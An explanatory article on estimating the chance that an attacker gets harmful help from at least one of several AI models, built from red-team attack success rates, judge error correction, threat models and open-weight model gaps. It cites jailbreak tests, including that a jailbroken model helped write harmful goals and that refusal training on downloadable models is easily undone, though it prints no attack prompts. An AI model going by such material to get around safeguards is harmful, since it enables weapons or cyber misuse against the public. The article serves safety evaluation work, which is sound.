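# Estimating the chance that an attacker succeeds on some AI model from red-team results on each

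## What an attack success rate measures and what it leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can answer detailed questions about chemistry, biology and computer security. Some answers would help a person build a weapon or break into a network, so the companies that run the models add safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help. A company may train its model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, monitor for misuse, and check who holds an account. The strength of these safeguards is separate from the model's capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply for it.

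A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work for one request but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". To learn how easily attackers could find jailbreaks, developers and outside evaluators use red teams, groups that play the attacker and record what gets through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Some systems required only basic attacks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours.

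The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals, or sometimes the share of attempts, on which a judge finds a success. A goal is one harmful request that the attacker wants answered. An attempt is one attack input sent to one model for one goal, together with the model's response. The judge, a person or a program, decides whether that response counts as a success.

The two versions can give very different rates. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds exactly once per goal. Its ASR is 10% if it counts attempts and 100% if it counts goals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeeded, but published rates usually give the share of goals that the attacker met. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow per goal.

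### From a harmful request to a percentage

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows where such a number comes from. It reports a test of leading commercial models' safeguards, carried out for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The final comparison covered Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI).

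The team began with 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are narrow technical requests, which outside specialists reviewed. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. (To write them, the team had help from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which says something about how available such help already is.)

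To test a candidate jailbreak on a goal from the cyber set, the team combined the two into one input and sent it through the provider's ordinary API, so the attack had to get past the provider's filters as well as the model's training. Three automated judges then each scored the response from 0 to 1. The first scored how fully the response complied with the request, the second how relevant it was to the goal, and the third how much it contained of a checklist of harmful content for that goal. The team counted a success only if the first two scores were at least 0.75 and the third was at least 0.5.

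That produces a single yes or no. The jailbreak's ASR on that model in that domain is the percentage of the domain's 72 goals that get a yes. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if its ASR was at least 75%, or 54 of the 72 goals.

Running every candidate on every goal would have cost too much, so the team screened them. It tried 1,500 candidates on eight goals per domain, dropped those that failed on more than half, tested the rest on 24 further goals, and ran only those that passed both rounds on the full set. A program had assembled 1,000 of the candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer had assembled the other 500 by hand. Of the random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the handmade candidates, the counts were 385 and 231. Neither set yielded a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

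Members of the red team labelled 600 responses by hand and, after rechecking the disputed ones, found that the automated judges' verdicts matched theirs in 89% of cases. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The reported rate is therefore probably too low for a model that is often attacked successfully, but it may be too high for one that almost never is, because a few false alarms could make up most of its count. The judges also did not check whether the instructions would work in practice, so "success" means a specific and relevant answer, which could still be wrong.

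Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from all the goals the evaluator cares about, under stated conditions and by a stated standard of success. If the evaluator changes the conditions, that probability changes too, and more testing won't make the two figures agree. For example, FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which helped to write the goals, blocked 100% of harmful requests when testers simply asked, but low-skill attackers who used jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the model very safe.

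### Two models and two goals

Evaluators mostly publish their results as one number per model. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, describes a benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that gives each system a "Resilience Gap", the difference between its safety score in normal use and its score under a standard set of attacks. Buyers can use such numbers to find the better-defended product, and developers can use them to check whether a new version improved on the old one.

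An attacker needs to succeed against only one model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its test, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. The cost of breaking the four tested models varied more than a hundredfold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had already argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that assessing models one at a time misses part of the misuse risk.

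A table of per-model rates is not enough to calculate the chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one model. Suppose there are two models, X and Y, and an attacker has two goals. Each model answers one of the goals and refuses the other, so each has an ASR of 50%, counted over goals.

| | First goal | Second goal | Share of goals answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both models fail on the same goal** | | | |
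| Model X | answered | refused | 50% |
| Model Y | answered | refused | 50% |
| Attacker who uses both | answered | refused | 50% |
| **The models fail on different goals** | | | |
| Model X | answered | refused | 50% |
| Model Y | refused | answered | 50% |
| Attacker who uses both | answered | answered | 100% |

In the upper case, the second model doesn't help the attacker, who gets one goal answered with or without it. In the lower case, it doubles the number of goals answered. A published table would list X at 50% and Y at 50% in both cases. It would not show which goals each model answered, because the evaluator drops that information when dividing successes by goals.

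Something close to the lower case appears in real data. Before trying any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues put all 360 goals to each model plainly, ten times each, and counted a goal as answered if at least one of the ten responses passed the judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one goal, an ASR of about 0.3%. The team's counts by domain show that these were different goals, one in cyber and the other in explosives. Someone who used both models would have had two goals answered, or about 0.6%. One goal in 360 is thin evidence, and a single mistake by the judges could have produced it.

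Grok 4.5 answered 15 goals in the same test and Claude Fable 5 answered none. A person with access to all four models could have got answers to 15, 16 or 17 goals, but we can't tell which from the published counts. Grok's 15 included three cyber goals and four explosives goals, so the one goal that GPT answered and the one that Gemini answered may or may not be among them. The range is small here because Grok answered far more goals than the other models. It could be large with several models of similar strength.

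### The average, the maximum and "at least one"

The attacker cares about an "at least one" probability, meaning the chance that one or more of several things happen. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the chance of no heads is a half times a half, or a quarter, so the chance of at least one head is three quarters.

If X and Y behaved like two separate coins on every goal, an attacker with access to both could therefore expect success on 75% of goals. That figure lies halfway between the 50% and the 100% in the table because it was calculated as if the coins were independent. If the coins were glued together with both heads facing up, they would always match, and the chance of at least one head would drop to 50%. If they were glued with one head up and one head down, a head would show every time. Each coin is still fair on its own in all these cases, so studying one coin at a time wouldn't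 reveal the glue.

People who want a single figure for a group of models often reach for the average instead, or for the maximum. Neither is a mistake in itself, but each fits a different person. With the counts from the no-jailbreak test, they come out like this:

| Summary | Whom it describes | Share of the 360 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A user who picks one of the four models at random and never switches | 1.2% |
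| Maximum | An attacker who uses only the weakest model | 4.2% |
| At least one | An attacker who tries all four models on every goal | 4.2% to 4.7% |

The average is the right figure for the first row because a random pick gives each model's rate an equal weight, and never switching means that a refusal ends the matter. A determined attacker does neither of these things. The average also moves in odd ways. Suppose a fifth company released a model that refused all 360 goals. The average would fall from 1.2% to 0.9%, which looks like progress, while an attacker could still get every answer that was available the day before. (Weighting the average by how many people use each model would make it a better description of the typical user, but that user still isn't the one to worry about.)

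The maximum, the highest success rate on any single model, is a better estimate. It assumes the attacker knows which model is weakest, which is fairly easy to find out from a public leaderboard. When one model is much weaker than the rest, as Grok was in this test, the maximum can be close to the attacker's overall chance of success. It is too low when several models are about equally weak but fail on different goals. For GPT and Gemini alone, the maximum is one goal in 360, but an attacker who uses both achieves two.

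The chance of succeeding on at least one model can't be lower than the highest chance on any single model, since an attacker with every model can do whatever an attacker with one model can. But the "at least one" figure assumes a persistent attacker. FAR.AI acknowledges in its announcement that an attacker might give up, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. Each of these would lower the real chance of success below the figure for someone who tries everything.

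To estimate that chance, an analyst first has to specify who the attacker is, which models they can use and what counts as success. The analyst then makes the per-model rates comparable and extends them to the number of attempts the attacker can make. Next, the analyst combines the rates, using evidence about how often the models fail on the same goals, and states how uncertain the result is. Finally, the analyst adjusts the estimate for how real attackers behave, including what they can afford and how likely they are to get caught.

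## Defining the attacker, the models and what counts as success

The chance of success somewhere is the probability that a specified attacker succeeds on at least one reachable model, meaning a model the attacker can use. It combines the at-budget success probability of each model, written p_i, which is the chance that the attacker succeeds on model i before running out of money or time. These probabilities depend on the attacker, the date and the definition of success, so those must be specified first.

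### The attacker and the models within reach

Security specialists start from a threat model, which is an account of the attackers, their capabilities and their objective (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this idea. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. For cyber attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The same model can have a very different p_i at each level, because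 a novice may copy a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails, while a specialist can spend weeks developing a new one.

The red team stands in for this attacker but never matches them exactly. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers who are, on average, more competent than the novices they represent. The estimate is then probably too high, which suits a developer trying to show that a risk is low. An analyst who wants the most likely figure would need to correct for this bias.

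The definition needs a separate line on access. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes access safeguards, which keep people out of a system altogether, from system safeguards, which stop the people inside from getting harmful help. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, so most lone attackers can't use it. If the stated attacker might get through the application, the analyst can keep the model on the list and include that chance in its p_i. For example, a 10% chance of getting an account and a 20% chance of then beating the system safeguards give a p_i of 2%.

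The list of models may also have to include more than chatbots. An interviewee for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) said a growing number of companies offer biological design tools through websites and APIs.

A product name doesn't identify a model closely enough, because it can cover variants that refuse harmful requests at very different rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, covers several variants of one OpenAI model. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused the harmful requests in one benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

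Safeguards also change after release, so the definition needs a date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 biology prompts, 398 of which a model should refuse from members of the public. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of these dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google added refusals at the API level. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse over the same period.

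### One answer, most answers or a whole project

A p_i is close to meaningless without a statement of what the attacker needs, because the same test result can imply different chances of success. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one of 360 harmful requests. An attacker who would accept any of those answers succeeded. An attacker who wanted one particular answer, equally likely to be any of the 360, had a 1 in 360 chance. An attacker who needed most of the answers in a domain failed.

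Defining success as "most goals" suits an attacker who is learning a field and will keep asking follow-up questions, which is why evaluators care so much about universal jailbreaks. Success on a whole project is closest to real harm but hardest to test, because the red team would have to carry out the dangerous project or find a harmless substitute. The definition should also cover whether answers from different models count towards the same total, since an attacker can split one task among several models.

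### A broken safeguard and a capable model

An attacker succeeds only if a model's safeguards fail and that model can give help that matters. Most red-team results cover only whether the safeguards fail.

In a 2025 trial, the organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete lab tasks that modelled the recovery of a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models and the rest only the internet, and the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks. For one task, 60 of the 77 people with language models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked,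 and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, which a judge could still have scored as a success.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence of what current models can do. It is still useful for setting a capability threshold, the lowest quality of help that counts. The right threshold depends on the attacker, because a specialist may already know everything in an explanation that would save a novice a month.

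Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that first checks that the model without safeguards could provide dangerous help, then tests the safeguards. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. This works for a single model already shown to be capable. In a comparison of several models, however, a weak model could score 1 for an answer that helps nobody, so an estimate that covers several models needs one standard for all of them.

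For example, a specified attacker might have a 1%, 2%, 10% and 30% chance of getting past the safeguards of four hypothetical models, A, B, C and D. If all four are capable enough to help the attacker, those are their p_i values, and the chance of succeeding on at least one model is at least 30%. If D is instead an old model whose answers wouldn't help this attacker, its p_i is zero however often its safeguards fail, and the minimum drops to 10%.

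### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of such an open-weight model can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. Many attackers wouldn't need to undo the training. When SecureBio ran its dangerous biology prompts on 52 open and closed models without any jailbreaks, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts.

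If an attacker can run and modify an open-weight model that clears the capability threshold, that model's p_i is near 1. Adding it to A, B, C and D raises the chance of success on at least one model to nearly 100%, and the companies behind the other four can do nothing to lower it. The estimate is therefore informative only about help that no downloadable model can yet give.

The best evidence on where that line lies comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI tested leading models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI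 made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Other estimates of the gap fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its October 2026 estimate on an index of cyber capability from the research institute Epoch AI. A Lyptus Research study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the gap at 5.7 months. The money involved is modest. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

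An average gap can hide quick changes. In July, AISI and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was well behind the leading American models, but its safeguards did not block exploit writing or other offensive work. Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones.

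Neither of those two models completed AISI's hardest test, a network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. So anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro already has a chance close to 1 of succeeding on at least one model, if the attack is within Kimi's abilities. The safeguards on the closed models still matter for an attack as hard as Zero Energy. If the gap holds, they will matter for perhaps half a year, and an estimate made today will be out of date in about the same time.

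The evidence for biology is thinner. SecureBio puts open models about four months behind, but that matches Epoch AI's May 2026 figure for general capability, and the gap in biology could be different. A fair test would require modifying the open model first, as an attacker could. OpenAI did this for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), training its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. That result was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but it can't be applied to the stronger open models released since.

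### Two meanings of a 1% chance

Model A has a p_i of 1%, and that figure could mean two different things.

A 1% chance of success could mean that, among attackers with identical skills and budgets, about one in a hundred succeeds by luck. Their results can differ because models often respond differently to the same input.

The probability could also describe the analyst's uncertainty. Suppose the red team found no jailbreak within this attacker's abilities, but the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that it missed one. If the jailbreak exists, every attacker of this kind will find it, and otherwise none will.

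For one attacker the two readings give the same number. They come apart when a hundred attackers try:

| | Luck | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for one attacker | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of successful attackers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one attacker succeeds | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred succeed | practically zero | 1% |

The expected number of successes is the number of attackers times the chance for each, 100 × 1% = 1. The 63% assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. The chance that all hundred fail is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about 63% for at least one success. A government that fears a single catastrophic success should care a great deal which column describes its situation.

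Real estimates mix doubt and luck. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so the doubt is usually more about whether the stated attacker would find one than about whether one exists. More testing can reduce that doubt, but it can't remove the luck. Murray and colleagues separate doubt from luck in their model of cyber risk. Each step of an attack has a probability of success, and each expert gives a range for that probability, which shows how unsure they are.

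Attackers also differ. If 1,000 novices have a 0.5% chance each and 20 specialists have a 40% chance each, the expected number of successes is 5 + 8 = 13. The average chance across all 1,020 people is about 1.3%, which describes neither group. A separate estimate for each type of attacker is better, and the expected numbers of successes can be added afterwards.

### From help to damage

An attacker who has obtained harmful help hasn't yet harmed anyone. Murray and colleagues model what follows for nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using four factors:

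expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The third factor is itself a product. An attack has to complete a series of steps, such as breaking into the network and then moving around inside it, and the model multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one worked. With five steps at 80% each, the whole attack has a 33% chance of success. If AI help makes one step certain, that chance rises only to 41%.

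Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, through either a jailbreak or a modified open-weight model. The chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one model can replace that assumption. For example, 100 attackers might each launch two attacks a year, with each successful attack causing $1 million of damage. If 5% of attacks succeed without AI help and 10% succeed with it, the expected damage is $10 million a year when no attacker gets help and $20 million when they all do. If each attacker has a 30% chance of getting help, the expected damage is $13 million.

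That calculation treats the attackers who get help as otherwise typical. But skilled attackers are more likely to get past the safeguards and may do more with what they obtain, so $13 million could be too low. Easy access to help might also attract new attackers, which would raise the first factor.

These later factors are much harder to pin down. Nine cybersecurity experts gave Murray and colleagues estimates for one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. An analyst who folds the chance of success somewhere into a damage figure makes it depend on those guesses, so it should have its own line, with its own definition. For the four invented models, that definition could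 read:

The chance of success somewhere is the probability that, on 1 December 2026, one attacker could get seriously harmful biological help from at least one reachable model. The attacker has no laboratory training, works alone for 80 hours over two weeks, uses ordinary paid accounts and has $2,000 to spend on AI. The reachable models are A, B, C and D, in the versions and with the safeguards that the public could use on that date; no downloadable model met the capability threshold. To succeed on a model, the attacker must get acceptable answers to at least 54 of 72 listed goals from that model alone. Biologists accept an answer if they judge it correct and usable by this attacker, and they apply the same standard to every model. The probability reflects both luck in the attempts and uncertainty about whether a working jailbreak exists that this attacker would find. It applies to one attacker,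 not a population, and does not include the chance that the attacker goes on to cause harm.

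## Making the rates from different models comparable

To estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one of models A, B, C and D, an analyst needs a p_i for each model. The evidence often comes from several teams, each of which chose its own models and test methods. The analyst has to check that the teams' rates measure the same thing before combining them.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the probabilities the rates estimate are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. For example, a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack coherence, even if the doctors counted the deaths accurately. If the trial used three years for both drugs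 but lost track of the patients on one of them, it would lack validity.

The threat model defines the probability that a success rate estimates. In a real test, a judge stands in for the true standard of success and a list of requests stands in for all the goals that matter, and either can be a poor substitute. For example, one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included ten about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so a model could answer most of them without doing much wrong.

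### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

The developers of one attack reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, compared with 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures had been calculated differently. The rival got one response per goal, while the new attack got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is 98%. Because the attacks got such different numbers of responses per goal, the two rates don't show which attack is better.

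Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repeating requests without any jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's responses vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one response passed the judge. The study that first published the requests, which used a different judge, reported 31% for the same model with one response per request. It also reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. If an analyst pooled the 83% with another model's single-response rate, the difference between the two rates would mostly reflect the number of attempts.

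The number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on 50 goals. The first attack succeeded on 32% of the goals with one response per goal, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses per goal, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The new limit also left the second attack with fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

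Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose in *The Great Pretender* that a jailbreak should count as successful only if every one of several evaluations finds a harmful response. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from inconsistency in the judge, not the models. At the highest judge temperature, one attack's ten-verdict rate fell from 86% to 32%. These tests used fairly small open-weight models, and in some of them changing one verdict changed the success rate by ten percentage points.

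Requiring every attempt to succeed makes sense for someone who wants to know how reliable a jailbreak is. It is the wrong count for an attacker who needs one good answer and can ignore nine refusals. The two counts also can't be converted into each other without the results for each goal, as a test with two goals and ten independent attempts at each shows:

| | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
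|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal succeeds half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One goal always succeeds, the other never does | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both rows have a single-attempt success rate of 50%, but an attacker with ten attempts nearly always succeeds in one case and succeeds only half the time in the other.

Studies also differ in whether the attacker has to use the same jailbreak for every goal. Suppose one jailbreak works on half the goals and another works on the other half. The best single jailbreak has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can choose a jailbreak for each goal succeeds on 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the name "Top-1" for both figures. They also distinguish rates measured on the goals used to develop a jailbreak from rates measured on new goals. If a team tries hundreds of jailbreaks on the same 50 goals and reports the best, some of that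 jailbreak's success is probably luck that won't carry over to new goals.

### Conversations and settings

Red-team tests also differ in whether the attacker can reply to a refusal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight open-weight models by Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. The average success rate was 13% for attacks made in a single message and 64% for attacks that developed over a conversation.

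If conversations simply multiplied every model's rate by five, an analyst could adjust for them. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found no such pattern in 15 closed models. Six of their results show how much the order changed:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
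| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning look equally weak against single-message attacks, but in conversations Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok without reasoning had the highest. The two Grok rows describe the same model with reasoning turned on or off. A published rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that omits this setting could be off by a factor of two.

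Cisco's percentages are unsuitable for direct use in an estimate for several reasons. The single messages and the conversations used different sets of requests, so conversation alone doesn't explain the gap between the columns. The 2025 study counted whole conversations, while the 2026 study counted individual attacks, nearly five per conversation, so Cisco's two conversation rates measure different things. In 2025, the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and scored the responses. In 2026, Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they tested models without the filters that a finished product might add. The requests also covered hate speech and profanity, which have little to do with seriously harmful help.

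Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. Chang and colleagues ran their tests with a Cisco product and recommended professional AI security solutions, and Cisco wrote in its summary of the later study that the findings were designed to inform capabilities like those in its AI Defense product. That is a reason to be wary of high rates across the board. But it doesn't explain the more useful finding here, which is that the order of the models changed, with Amazon's doing much better in conversations and Google's much worse.

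An attacker can choose whichever settings suit them, within what the provider allows. A rate from the default settings would describe only an attacker who leaves them unchanged. If the public can hold a multi-turn conversation and switch reasoning off, the rate for the pool should therefore come from a test that did both.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two teams that agree on everything so far could still get different rates from the same responses if they use different judges. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks on three models with two judges. A program that looked only for phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful. A language model, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 2.7%. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one of the models, they found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing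 it or giving any help.

Part of that gap comes from different definitions of success, and no formula can fix it. The analyst has to choose the definition that fits the estimate. Once the definition is settled, a judge can still make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the judge will report on average:

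observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

They describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports a rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system (0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%), and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second (0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46%). The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it, which the judge's 80% accuracy would not reveal.

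An analyst who knows the two error rates can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is then 50% for both systems, because (60 − 30) / 60 = (46 − 16) / 60 = 0.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Statisticians have long used the correction to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

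FAR.AI's automated judges had a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%. The table applies these realistic error rates to four true rates. The last column shows the result of correcting with an FPR of 2.3% when the FPR on a particular model is really 3.3%.

| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Corrected rate if the FPR is one point higher than the analyst thinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
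| 10% | 9.7% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 30.9% |

False positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. The correction works well at 30%, where an error of one percentage point in the FPR hardly matters, but at 1% the same error more than doubles the estimate. The low rates that developers of well-defended models report are therefore the hardest to correct.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is then close to zero. If the difference is 0.74, as for FAR.AI's judges, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 1.4 points. If it is 0.1, the same error moves the corrected rate by ten points. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows with the inverse square of the difference,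 so halving the difference roughly doubles the margin of error. If the difference is zero, the judge is guessing and the formula can't be used.

When the observed rate is below the FPR, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means that false alarms could account for every success the judge reported. A reported rate of 0% is also hard to interpret, because the judge might have missed every real success. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the cases.

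A judge's TPR and FPR can differ between models, so measuring them requires people to label a sample of each model's responses. Fiedler had two language models judge answers to exam questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. For one judge on biology questions, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that ranked their accuracy in the wrong order.

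As with exam answers, a judge's accuracy on responses to harmful requests can depend on which model wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful help, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses so that guessing would score 50%. On responses to requests without a jailbreak, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. Judges would score higher in an ordinary test, because this sample contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals.

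### False alarms across twenty models

A judge's false-positive rate of 1% is harmless for one response from one model, but false positives accumulate when estimating the chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one model. That estimate counts a goal as achieved if the judge marks any model's response as a success, so each extra model adds another chance of a false positive.

Suppose twenty models each give one harmless response to the same request, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each response as harmful. If its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly rejects all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one model is wrongly judged to have given harmful help. On a list of 72 goals, the judge would wrongly mark about 13 as achieved on at least one of the twenty models, compared with less than one for a single model. With ten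 responses from each model, the chance of at least one such error per goal rises from 18% to 87%.

Many judges have a false-positive rate above 1%. The rate for FAR.AI's judges is 2.3%, which gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm among the twenty responses. *JailMeter* (2026) compared several evaluation methods on one labelled set of responses. About 47% of the responses flagged by the method from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, weren't successes by *JailMeter*'s standard. The published scores imply that this method has a false-positive rate of about 21%, which makes at least one false alarm among twenty responses almost certain.

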